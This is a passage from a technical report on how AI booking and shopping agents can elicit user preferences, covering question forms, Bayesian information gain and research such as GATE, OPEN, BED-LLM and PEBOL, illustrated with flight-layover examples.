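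The demographic adjustment is hard to defend on statistical grounds, even without the ethical objections. Gender, age and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in answers to the general question. Adding income, wealth, education, occupation, religion and many other details raised this to 17%. Asking the question directly takes the user a few seconds, and about 61% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people.

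Demographic averages could still help with users who skip the question, but in Germany only one person in 300 skipped it. More of an agent's users may skip it, since they face a booking screen instead of an interviewer. The agent could use the same moderately cautious default for all of these users, whatever their age or gender, and ask again when the answer would change what it books.

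## Wording follow-up questions in ordinary language

When the answer to a general question isn't enough to make a booking, the agent has to ask something more specific. A developer could write these follow-up questions in advance, but a language model can fit each one to the trip and to what the user has already said.

The model writes the questions and predicts what the user would accept. It writes each question from a description of what the agent needs to learn, the conversation so far, and an instruction to ask whatever would be most informative next. When the conversation is finished, the model receives it along with a new case, such as an itinerary, and gives the probability that this user would accept it. The conversation serves as the user model, so the agent doesn't have to calculate r.

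Li, Tamkin and colleagues called this method generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023; published version 2025). They instructed the model to keep each question short, explain any jargon, and ask about things that earlier questions had missed.

### Weighing accuracy against effort

A good set of questions should teach the agent a lot and cost the user little. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to make as small as possible, on average across users:

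α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the user has told the agent, and C(s) is the effort it took her to say it, measured for example in minutes or words typed. f is her judgement of each case, f̂(s) is the model's prediction of that judgement, and A is the average gap between the two. The weights α and β set how much her effort and the model's errors count.

Suppose an agent gets about 20% of bookings wrong after asking three quick questions, which take half a minute, and about 15% wrong after a five-minute conversation. The conversation takes 4.5 minutes longer and prevents about one error in every 20 bookings. If we measure effort in minutes, the conversation is justified for a single booking only when avoiding an error is worth more than 90 minutes of the user's time. If the same answers serve ten bookings, the threshold falls to nine minutes.

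GATE's questions took three forms. The flight versions in the table are new.

| Form | Sample from the experiments | Flight version |
|---|---|---|
| Example to judge | Would you read this article? (with the title and description of an invented article on fusion cuisine) | Would you take this flight? (with times, price and a 50-minute layover) |
| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? | Do you mind short layovers? |
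| Open-ended question | What are your hobbies, and why do they captivate you? | What matters to you when you change planes? |

Users could type whatever they liked in reply to any question. In one conversation about email addresses, the model asked a single yes-or-no question about both subdomains and special characters. The participant replied that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not. An interface with only "yes" and "no" buttons would have lost most of that answer.

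### What five minutes of questions achieved

Li and colleagues divided 388 people into groups of about 20 to 30. Most of them answered questions from GPT-4 for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. For comparison, other groups spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. In the articles task, two more groups labelled real news articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged cases the model had not seen: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 email addresses.

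Li and colleagues scored the model by the probability it gave to each participant's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. They tracked minute by minute how far this score rose above the model's score with no information, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that reached the same level later.

Open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the bread. They also did better than both kinds of labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the difference for the bread was not statistically significant. Scores at the end of the five minutes differed less clearly between methods, so the questions mainly helped the model learn faster,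 and further questions may have added little.

The result for email addresses is weaker than it sounds, because the written descriptions made the model's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles gave their coverage of what mattered an average rating of 5.3 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

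Ellis and Huang likewise found that people writing instructions for choosing gambles don't know what to mention. Participants also rated mental demand from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high), and they generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description. The difference was clearest for examples and yes-or-no questions, so the most informative form for articles was not the easiest to answer.

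### What newer models do

A better model does not necessarily learn more from the same answers. When Li and colleagues gave the conversations to the newer GPT-4o, open-ended questions still came out ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o seemed to give more weight to mistaken or careless answers than GPT-4 had.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) describes a much harder test. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten main questions and three to five follow-ups adapted to their answers. They then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time.

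Adapting the follow-ups didn't help either. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, predictions were 40.2% accurate with the adapted questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. Su and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to search the interviews for the cause of GPT-5's errors. For 85% of the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

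The interviews did contain information about personality, since they raised the share of people whose personality type GPT-5 could identify within two guesses from 33% to 54%. But they covered ten broad psychological themes, while GATE's questions were about the kind of judgement the model later had to predict. A traveller might talk for an hour about her childhood and career without revealing whether she would risk a short layover, so an agent is more likely to find out if it asks about layovers.

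Direct questions worked fairly well in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, although they were volunteers from an AI company and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend.

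One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had learned his taste well but evidently didn't know what he owned. Asking him "Is there anything you already have and don't need another of?" would probably have prevented the purchase.

### What each form asks of the user

People can answer questions quickly when there are two answers to choose from. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes a system that asks questions to work out which object a person wants it to find. In a test with 20 people, the median response took 2.69 seconds for a two-answer question and 9.25 seconds for an open-ended one, and all 20 preferred the two-answer form. Even when people could write freely, 89% of their Korean-language answers were three words or fewer.

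At that speed, a user could answer three questions with two possible answers each in the time one open question takes. Those three answers can distinguish at most eight kinds of traveller, and only kinds the agent had already thought of. An open answer such as "my knee hurts" is just as short but could change the whole search. However, these times come from a task in which people identified objects, and choosing between itineraries would take longer with either kind of question.

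Graded options suit preferences that are a matter of degree. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the instructions for one question-asking model suggest a scale from 1 to 5 for how much detail the user wants, with labels such as "brief overview" and "very detailed". The labels reduce the risk that people will interpret the same number differently. For a layover, the agent could offer actual times: under one hour, one to two hours, two to four hours, or longer. The same instructions call for leaving anything the user has no strong preference about out of the model's profile of the user. An "I don't mind" option would let an agent do the same instead of storing a preference the user doesn't have.

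When a question offers two concrete options, the user has to compare them, but she doesn't have to think of the alternatives or put a number on her feelings. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested questions like this, each stating one benefit and one downside of each option. Their 180 participants considered an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about each decision, such as whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone do it.

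People rated these questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. When asked whether answering took extra effort, they gave an average of only 2.8 out of 7. Those who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant than those who hadn't (5.3 versus 4.9 out of 7).

But people who had answered questions checked the recommendations less carefully, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. For example, one was for a lock that would arrive in two weeks when it had to be installed within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Among those who had answered questions, acceptance was 60% when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43%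 when it didn't.

An agent booking a flight might ask whether the traveller prefers a long or a short layover, then choose a flight that has the long layover she wants but arrives after her meeting has started. She may assume that the agent has dealt with the timing because they just discussed the layover. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about, and show users which requirements they have checked. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of seeing a recommendation that matched one's answers. The participants also didn't have to live with the result, and people may read more carefully when they are spending their own money.

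### A gamble rewritten as a flight question

Row 4 of Holt and Laury's price list could be written as the question "Would you rather have a 40% chance of $2.00 and a 60% chance of $1.60, or a 40% chance of $3.85 and a 60% chance of $0.10?"

For the trip with one connection, the agent could ask: "I found two ways to get there. One has a long layover and takes 14 to 16 hours. The other has a short layover. Out of ten trips like that, about four take 8 hours, and the other six take 20 because of delays and missed connections. Which should I book?"

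The choice is still between a safer and a riskier option with the same odds, but the user has less to work out. The outcomes are now hours of travel, so the user doesn't have to convert an attitude to small sums of money into an attitude to delays. Counts out of ten replace the percentages. The safer option no longer lists odds, because 14 and 16 hours are close enough to give as a range. The question still has to include the odds of the short layover, because an optimistic traveller would otherwise substitute her own.

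Her answer applies directly to this booking. If she takes the short layover, the agent also learns that a 40% chance of a smooth connection is enough for her on a trip like this. If she takes the long one, she either needs a better chance than that or has another reason to avoid the short one.

A drawback of the new wording is that her answer reflects more than her attitude to risk, because twenty hours of travel may mean a night in an airport or a missed wedding. This matters only for future bookings. A traveller who chose the long layover because of a wedding may happily take the short one on a later trip. The agent can ask an open question, such as "What put you off the short layover?" Even from a three-word reply, it could learn whether to remember the choice or treat it as an exception.

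### Questions that suggest their answer

A small change would turn the flight question into a leading one, such as "You wouldn't want to risk a night in the airport, would you?" This wording raises a possibility the user had not mentioned, presents it as the likely result, and implies which answer is sensible. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer for qualitative research, defines leading questions as those that introduce new content, contain hidden assumptions or implicitly judge an answer.

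An automated audit gave the lowest neutrality rating to only two questions from the AI interviewer SparkMe and three from another, MimiTalk. So language models can ask fairly neutral questions when their developers want them to. But a company that runs a booking agent may earn more from one itinerary than another, which gives it a reason to prefer a slanted question.

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after talking to the model with the share among those who had only written a description, and found no noticeable difference. This suggests that the questions didn't push people in one general direction, but it doesn't rule out that they moved some people one way and others the opposite way, since those changes would cancel out in the averages.

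Leading questions can be subtle. If an agent says only that six out of ten trips with a short layover go wrong, the layover will probably sound worse than if the agent says only that four out of ten go well. The agent should give both numbers.

### Questions that build on a wrong answer

A follow-up question usually depends on what the user has said before. *LLMREI* (2025), a study of AI interviewers that ask people what they need from new software, found that about half of the models' questions depended strongly on earlier answers. Such questions make the interviewer seem attentive, but one mistake can affect all the questions that follow.

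One of GATE's conversations about email addresses shows how such a mistake can start. A participant said no when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol. GPT-4o concluded that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", but the participant accepted it. Li and colleagues regard the answer as noise, but the participant may have meant only that a period wasn't necessary, in which case the question's wording caused the mistake. Asking "Would you accept this address?" would have avoided the ambiguity.

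Another of their tests used Mixtral, an open model, to ask the questions. After one participant mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction, its questions were about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant finally asked to talk about running instead, its next question was whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

An agent can word its questions so that users can correct its mistaken assumptions. Suppose a user clicked the wrong button, and the agent concluded that she likes long layovers. If it then asks, "Since you like long layovers, would you prefer three hours or five?", she has to choose between two things she doesn't want. Asking "How long would you like between flights?", with options from one hour to five, gives the agent the same detail and also lets it notice the mistake.

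Asking the user to confirm every answer would be even safer, but it would be tedious. In a shopping test discussed below, one-fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked people to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. Confirmation makes more sense for answers with serious consequences, such as a rating that would put a user in the most risk-loving class.

### Questions about something the user has never considered

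A first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say what lug depth she prefers if she doesn't know that lugs are the ridges on the sole, or that their depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use this example to argue that agents wrongly treat users as experts who know what they want and only need to be asked. An agent should often help people form a preference before asking them to state it.

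Saracay and colleagues' model of how this happens, CoPref, gives each user a set of features on which she has a preference so far. The set starts small, and a feature is added only if the agent does something that suits its type. The three types of feature come from information economics. The flight examples below were written for this report.

| Type of feature | What lets the user form a preference | Flight example |
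|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The most she will pay |
| Experience | Examples to look at or compare | Whether an early departure is worth a shorter journey |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether both flights are on one ticket |

"Do you mind separate tickets?" is a poor question for someone who has never missed a connection. The agent could say: "These flights are on separate tickets, so if the first is late, you may have to pay for a new second flight. For $80 more, I can get you a single ticket, and the airline would have to rebook you. Which would you like?" This could be a leading question by *SparkMe*'s definition because it introduces new content. But a user who doesn't know these facts can't give a useful answer, and the agent can limit its influence by stating the cost as well as the benefit.

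To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer at once, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature was of the same type for everyone, so a developer can't decide in advance which ones need explaining.

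These figures may overstate how much the help achieved. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success, and someone who has just read an explanation may feel obliged to give one. The study also didn't check whether the preferences lasted or led to better purchases.

For a larger test, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with simulated shoppers who follow CoPref's rules. Each shopper is based on a real person's history with clothes, films or books, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the agent succeeds if she picks the target.

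Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to develop them in conversation. GPT-5.2 reached 57% with shoppers who could answer any question and 28% with CoPref shoppers. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category.

The models asked enough questions but still often failed. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, but it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and left the rest of the work to its search. The older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini used all five turns and had the highest average success rate, 36%. The models showed plenty of examples, but their descriptions often repeated features the shopper already knew about. None of them offered explanations, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. When Saracay and colleagues replaced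 GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose to 46%.

That improvement might not carry over to people. A piece of clothing in CoShop has about 37 relevant features on average, and a simulated shopper takes in all of them without getting tired. A real person would probably stop reading, which is the overload that short questions are meant to avoid. An agent has to pick the one or two unfamiliar features that could change the decision, such as the separate tickets. CoShop is also built on the assumption that explanations work, so it can show that models don't offer them but not how much real customers would benefit.

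Another shopping benchmark, *AcCoRD* (2026), also uses unusual product options to create preferences that a user would be unlikely to mention unprompted. Tests like these are a useful correction to benchmarks in which every simulated user has an answer ready.

### Training a model to ask

Most of these systems use written instructions to get good questions from a model, but a developer can also train a model to ask them. For *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) created training data by starting from complete profiles of people's taste in films and working backwards.

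A large model first ordered the items in a profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each. The researchers then removed the most specific item, such as a dislike of animated musicals, and recorded the question that would recover it. Next they removed the favourite directors, then the preferred kind of humour, and so on until the profile was empty. Each step paired an incomplete profile with a good next question. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, on these pairs to generate a question suited to the information already in a profile.

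After training, the model asked first about broad topics such as genre and decade, then about directors and visual style, and finally about details such as special effects. Montazeralghaem and colleagues let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions and compared the resulting profile with the true one. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure. Storing each question along with its answer also helped the trained model avoid repeating itself.

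The simulated user could look up every answer in the profile, so it resembled the expert users that Saracay and colleagues criticise. Matching the wording of a profile also doesn't show that a person would enjoy the recommended film. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes training with simulated users who are less sure what they want. Their wishes form a tree that runs from vague to specific, and a user may recognise a wish only when the assistant brings it up. Someone who will eventually want a story about a pet might at first say only "maybe a smaller animal?" According to Saracay and colleagues, training with simulated users of this kind has made real users more satisfied.

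Going from general to specific questions is natural when someone has time to talk about films. It works less well for a traveller booking one flight, because her answer to a general question about risk is little help in predicting what she will do on a particular trip. The agent could start by asking about the layover if that answer would reduce its uncertainty most.

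## Choosing the next question and updating the user model

An agent can work out which question's answer would reduce its uncertainty most if it can estimate how likely each kind of user is and how each kind would answer. Bayesian methods combine these estimates in a short calculation, which the agent repeats after every answer.

### From prior to posterior

Suppose the agent recognises two types of traveller: cautious ones, who want the long layover, and bold ones, who want the short one. Before asking anything, it gives each type a probability. These probabilities, called its prior, could come from a self-rating or from other travellers' bookings. In this example, both types are equally likely.

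The agent also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a given type of user would choose a particular answer. Suppose it asks the plain question about the two itineraries, and 10% of users of each type pick the one that doesn't suit them because they are in a hurry or misread the screen. A cautious user then chooses the long layover with probability 0.9, and a bold user with probability 0.1.

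Bayes' rule turns the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after the answer:

P(θ | y, q) = P(y | θ, q) × P(θ) / P(y | q)

Here θ is the type of user, q is the question and y is the answer. P(y | q) is the probability of that answer averaged over all types, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. If the user chooses the long layover, the probability that she is cautious becomes

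0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

This posterior is the prior for the next question. Suppose the agent then offers her a choice between two gambles, a question that users answer wrongly 30% of the time, and she picks the one a bold user would want. The probability that she is cautious falls from 0.9 to about 0.79. An agent that relied only on her latest answer would treat her as bold.

The likelihood can also describe mistakes that mostly go in one direction. Suppose confused users tend to choose the safer gamble, so that cautious users pick it 95% of the time and bold users 45% of the time. Starting from even odds, a safe answer raises the probability that the user is cautious to only 68%, while a risky answer raises the probability that she is bold to 92%. The agent doesn't need to correct her answer, because the calculation already gives a safe choice less weight.

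But this works only if the likelihood is realistic. If the agent assumes that users make mistakes 10% of the time and the true rate is 30%, then after two answers that agree, it will be 99% sure of the user's type when it should be only 84% sure.

### Ranking questions by expected information gain

To compare questions before asking them, the agent needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

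H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

The sum runs over all types of user, and the unit is the bit. With two equally likely types, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90–10 it is 0.47 bits, and it falls to zero when the agent is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

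For the two questions above, starting from even odds, this gives:

| Question | Wrong answers | Probability of the likelier type after one answer | Entropy left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two gambles | 30% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Choice between two layovers | 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

With these error rates, the layover question gives the agent more than four times as much information as the gamble question, even though the gamble question looks more precise because it states exact prizes and chances and each answer corresponds to a known range of r. If nobody made mistakes, either question would yield the full bit. An agent that asked only about gambles and went with the majority of the answers would need nine of them to identify the user's type as reliably as it could from one answer about layovers. Even nine would be enough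 only if the user's mistakes were independent, and someone who has misunderstood gambles will probably misunderstand all nine questions.

The 30% error rate is plausible for a demanding task. The Danish adults described earlier had about a 26% chance of choosing a clearly worse gamble, which would yield 0.17 bits. Canadian students on complex lists seemed to choose at random about 40% of the time, which makes 20% of answers wrong and yields 0.28 bits. The 10% error rate for layovers is only an assumption. If the true rate were 20%, the layover question would also yield 0.28 bits, so a developer should measure how often users contradict themselves on each kind of question before relying on the ranking.

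The same trade-off applies to questions with more options. Suppose there are four equally likely types of traveller, and one question has a separate option for each. Perfect answers would yield 2 bits, twice as much as perfect answers to a two-option question that separates the two more cautious types from the two bolder ones. But if users pick at random half the time because four options are too much to compare, the four-option question yields 0.45 bits, while the two-option question with 10% wrong answers yields 0.53 bits. If users pick at random only 40% of the time, the four-option question yields 0.64 bits and becomes the better choice.

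A question's value also depends on what the agent already knows. If a self-rating had shifted the odds to 70–30, the layover question would still yield 0.46 bits, so starting with a rough self-rating hardly reduces the need to ask it. After one answer about layovers moved the odds to 90–10, a second question of the same quality would yield only 0.21 bits.

### Choosing gambles one at a time

Economists have used this procedure to shorten the tasks used to estimate a risk parameter. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a version called DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation). It starts with a prior over parameters such as r, offers the choice between gambles that should be most informative, updates the prior with the answer, and repeats. It also estimates how consistently each person chooses.

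A simpler adaptive method would use each answer to rule out half of the remaining range of r. Suppose r could lie in any of eight intervals. Three correct answers would identify the right one, but if each answer is wrong 20% of the time, the method succeeds only 51% of the time. A mistake on the first question is especially harmful, because the remaining questions all search the wrong half. DOSE keeps some probability on the half that an answer makes less likely, so later answers can shift probability back to it.

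Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on the answers that 120 laboratory participants had given to 140 questions about gambles. With 20 questions picked separately for each person, DOSE recovered most of the information in all 140. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial participants, its estimates were at least twice as close to the true values as those from a price list or from Eckel and Grossman's menu.

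The method also worked outside the laboratory, with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who answered for real money and again six months later. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the estimates of risk attitude were more stable over time than those from established methods, and that people finished sooner. According to the 2018 paper, people of high and low cognitive ability needed about the same time for DOSE, whereas price lists took everyone longer, especially people of low ability. The price-list results were also less stable for the least consistent participants, but the DOSE results were not.

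Results from DOSE complicate the earlier conclusion that mistakes could explain the apparent link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. DOSE allows for mistakes, and its estimates still showed that people of higher ability were less risk averse. The price lists in the same survey showed no statistically significant link until Chapman and colleagues restricted the analysis to people who chose consistently. Noise may therefore hide a real link as well as create a false one. This is one survey against a review of 30 studies, so an agent still has little reason to infer a user's risk attitude from her skill with numbers.

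The survey also shows that a prior drawn from one group can be wrong for another. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion, which is how much more a loss matters to a person than an equal gain. Among 439 participants in earlier laboratory and student studies that used DOSE, the median was 1.99, so a loss counted about twice as much as an equal gain, and only 10% gave losses less weight than gains. In the American population, the median was 0.98, and 53% gave losses less weight. An agent with a prior based on students would start wrong about roughly half of its users. Twenty answers would largely correct this, but an agent that asks only two or three questions depends heavily on its prior.

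Twenty gambles are still too many for someone who wants to book a flight. DOSE can rank its questions only because a gamble consists entirely of prizes and their probabilities. For a flight or a news article, someone must first decide which features belong in the user model.

### Comparisons chosen by calculation and worded by a language model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system in which GPT-4 names the features and words the questions. A separate Bayesian model chooses which questions to ask and records what the answers show about the user's preferences.

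For news articles, GPT-4 named ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. The user model has a weight for each feature, which is positive if the feature attracts the reader and negative if it puts her off. The prior for every weight is centred on zero, with a wider spread for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher. An option's utility U is the sum of the weights of the features it has, and the probability that the user chooses option a over option b is

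P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b))).

If the two utilities are equal, the user is equally likely to choose either option. If a's utility is higher by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, allows for more mistakes when the utilities are close.

Each option in a question has two of the ten features. Handa and colleagues chose these numbers after preliminary tests as the best balance between mental effort and information. For a traveller, a question in this format might be "Would you rather have an early departure and a long layover, or a late departure and a short one?" Two features out of ten give 45 possible options and 990 possible comparisons. To choose a comparison, OPEN keeps a set of imaginary users, each with different weights, and calculates which comparison has the highest expected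 information gain. GPT-4 puts that comparison into a sentence and invents an example article for each option. After the answer, OPEN gives more weight to the imaginary users who would probably have answered the same way, and draws a new set that resembles them.

In the experiment, groups of about 40 people in the United States answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. As in the tests of GATE, methods scored higher if their predictions improved quickly. The groups differed in how their questions were chosen, and Handa and colleagues also varied whether GPT-4 or the Bayesian model made the predictions.

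When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise comparisons, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the comparisons. But the best results came from OPEN's comparisons with the Bayesian model's predictions. The Bayesian model could not use open-ended answers because it had no likelihood for free text. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether comparisons are better questions, but it does show that they can be more useful than open-ended ones when the agent has an explicit user model to store the answers in.

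Choosing the comparisons by calculation also helped. When the Bayesian model made the predictions in both cases, OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 wrote without a calculation. One participant who was given GPT-4's comparisons complained that the system should have compared their previous choices with each other.

Another group saw OPEN's comparisons as lists of ones and zeros, with a key that explained the features. Expected information gain was calculated the same way for these questions as for the ones in plain sentences, because OPEN's likelihood had no term for how hard a question was to read. But the predictions were significantly worse, and one participant was "thoroughly confused". This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the example of the gamble and the layover, because it changed how hard the questions were to read without changing their content.

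Participants who received plain sentences rated comparisons about as mentally demanding as open-ended questions. Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. People may know that science matters more to them than celebrities without being able to say how much more, and a series of comparisons can estimate the difference.

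OPEN's main limitation is that its list of features never changes. If the language model leaves out whether both flights are on one ticket, none of the 990 comparisons can reveal that the user cares about it.

### Why an unpredictable answer may teach nothing

A tempting shortcut is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, explain why this fails, using an equivalent way of writing expected information gain:

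EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | θ, q)

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew what kind of user it had. For the layover question, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits, so the difference is again 0.53 bits.

They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the agent already knows that the mystery person is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97, of which only 0.17 would remain if the agent knew who the man was, so the question's expected information gain is 0.80. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89, but 0.88 would remain even if the agent knew who he was, so the expected gain is only 0.01. Similarly, a travel agent that asked "Window or aisle?" would learn little about a user's layover preferences,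 even if it couldn't predict the answer.

BED-LLM applies the formula without a fixed list of features. A language model writes a varied set of hypotheses about the user. In a test with films, each hypothesis is a short description of a possible user's taste. The model discards hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers and proposes several multiple-choice questions. It then estimates how the person in each remaining description would answer each question, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

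Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game 20 Questions, with six language models guessing animals, celebrities and things. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over instructing the model to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the rate rose from 45% to 86%. When GPT-4o itself picked the most informative question from the same candidates, it succeeded only 50% of the time.

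Checking the hypotheses against earlier answers mattered even more. Without that check, GPT-4o's success rate with animals fell from 93% to 25%. Language models often keep considering possibilities that the conversation has ruled out, and become too sure of a few. This is a reason not to follow GATE in using the conversation alone as the user model.

The gains were smaller in the film test, which is closer to an agent's work. The program asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations suited the users better than those from plain instructions, but choosing questions by how unpredictable their answers were gave no improvement. Choosing better questions helps less when the answers depend less on what the agent wants to know. An animal's identity determines whether it has stripes, but someone who likes slow dramas may answer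 a question about comedies either way.

For an overloaded user, the second term of the formula is the least reliable. BED-LLM uses the language model to estimate how consistently a person with given tastes would answer. This estimate can reveal an irrelevant or ambiguous question, but the model has no information about how tired this user is or how often people misread a choice between gambles. DOSE estimates consistency from the person's own answers, which requires more answers. A developer could also supply an error rate for each type of question, measured across many users.

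### Searching for one good option

An agent booking one flight can leave much of its uncertainty about the user unresolved. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PEBOL, which looks for the user's favourite option rather than modelling her taste in general.

PEBOL stores two numbers for each option, α and β, which both start at 1. It estimates how much the user would like the option as α / (α + β), and the estimate becomes more certain as the two numbers grow. In each turn, it selects an option that is promising or whose estimate is still uncertain. A language model then describes an aspect of that option in at most three words and turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as "Are you interested in movies with patriotic themes?" Austin and colleagues kept the questions short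 partly to reduce the load on the user, who may not know the options.

A second model estimates the probability w that each option fits the answer. PEBOL adds w to the option's α and 1 − w to its β. Suppose the user says she likes long layovers. An itinerary that fits this with probability 0.9 now has α = 1.9 and β = 1.1, so its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.63. The estimate for an itinerary that fits with probability 0.1 falls to 0.37. One short answer changes the estimate for every itinerary on the list without the user having to compare any of them.

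Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL with 100 simulated users, each of whom liked one of 100 restaurants, films or recipes. Each list of ten recommendations scored 1 if the right item came first, one-half if second, one-third if third, and so on, and zero if the item was missing. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27. GPT-3.5, which PEBOL used to write its questions, averaged 0.12 when it ran the whole conversation itself, and the newer Gemini Pro averaged 0.17. PEBOL's lead over Gemini Pro was smaller for films (0.18 versus 0.15) and almost zero for recipes (0.17 versus 0.16).

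PEBOL generally stayed ahead when a quarter or half of the answers were random. Without a record of the aspects it had already asked about, its score for restaurants fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

### Learning from other people's preferences

OPEN and PEBOL both start without data about real users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes CAPE, a system that first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. CAPE can then predict preferences it hasn't asked about. For example, if people who dislike a conversational tone usually want formal definitions, a user's answer about tone also changes CAPE's estimate of whether that user wants formal definitions.

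In the tests, simulated users wanted different styles of answer to medical, mathematical and everyday questions from an AI model. For each task, CAPE could ask each user about five of 15 possible preferences, of which a typical user held only two to four. The score was 0% for an answer that ignored the user's preferences and 100% for one based on her full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8%. A vastly larger language model, which had learned to ask questions by trial and error (reinforcement learning), averaged 68.5%. On the mathematical tasks, it asked every user the same list of questions.

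A baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user had average preferences scored about 75%. Asking five questions added only about five points. Choosing those questions adaptively rather than at random mattered even less. Adaptive choice closed 24% of the gap left by the baseline, compared with 21% for random choice, a difference about equal to the gain from asking one more question. Most of CAPE's advantage came from modeling how preferences correlate.

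That advantage may be smaller for risk, because a person's attitude in one part of life only roughly predicts her attitude in another. The simulated users also never gave noisy or inconsistent answers, so CAPE may have learned more from the five questions than it would with real people.

### Several kinds of question, one user model

OPEN could not learn from free text, and it relied on a language model's guess about which features matter. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) extends OPEN's design to address both problems. GUIDE chooses an investment portfolio, so it is also closer than OPEN to the decisions for which economists measure risk attitude.

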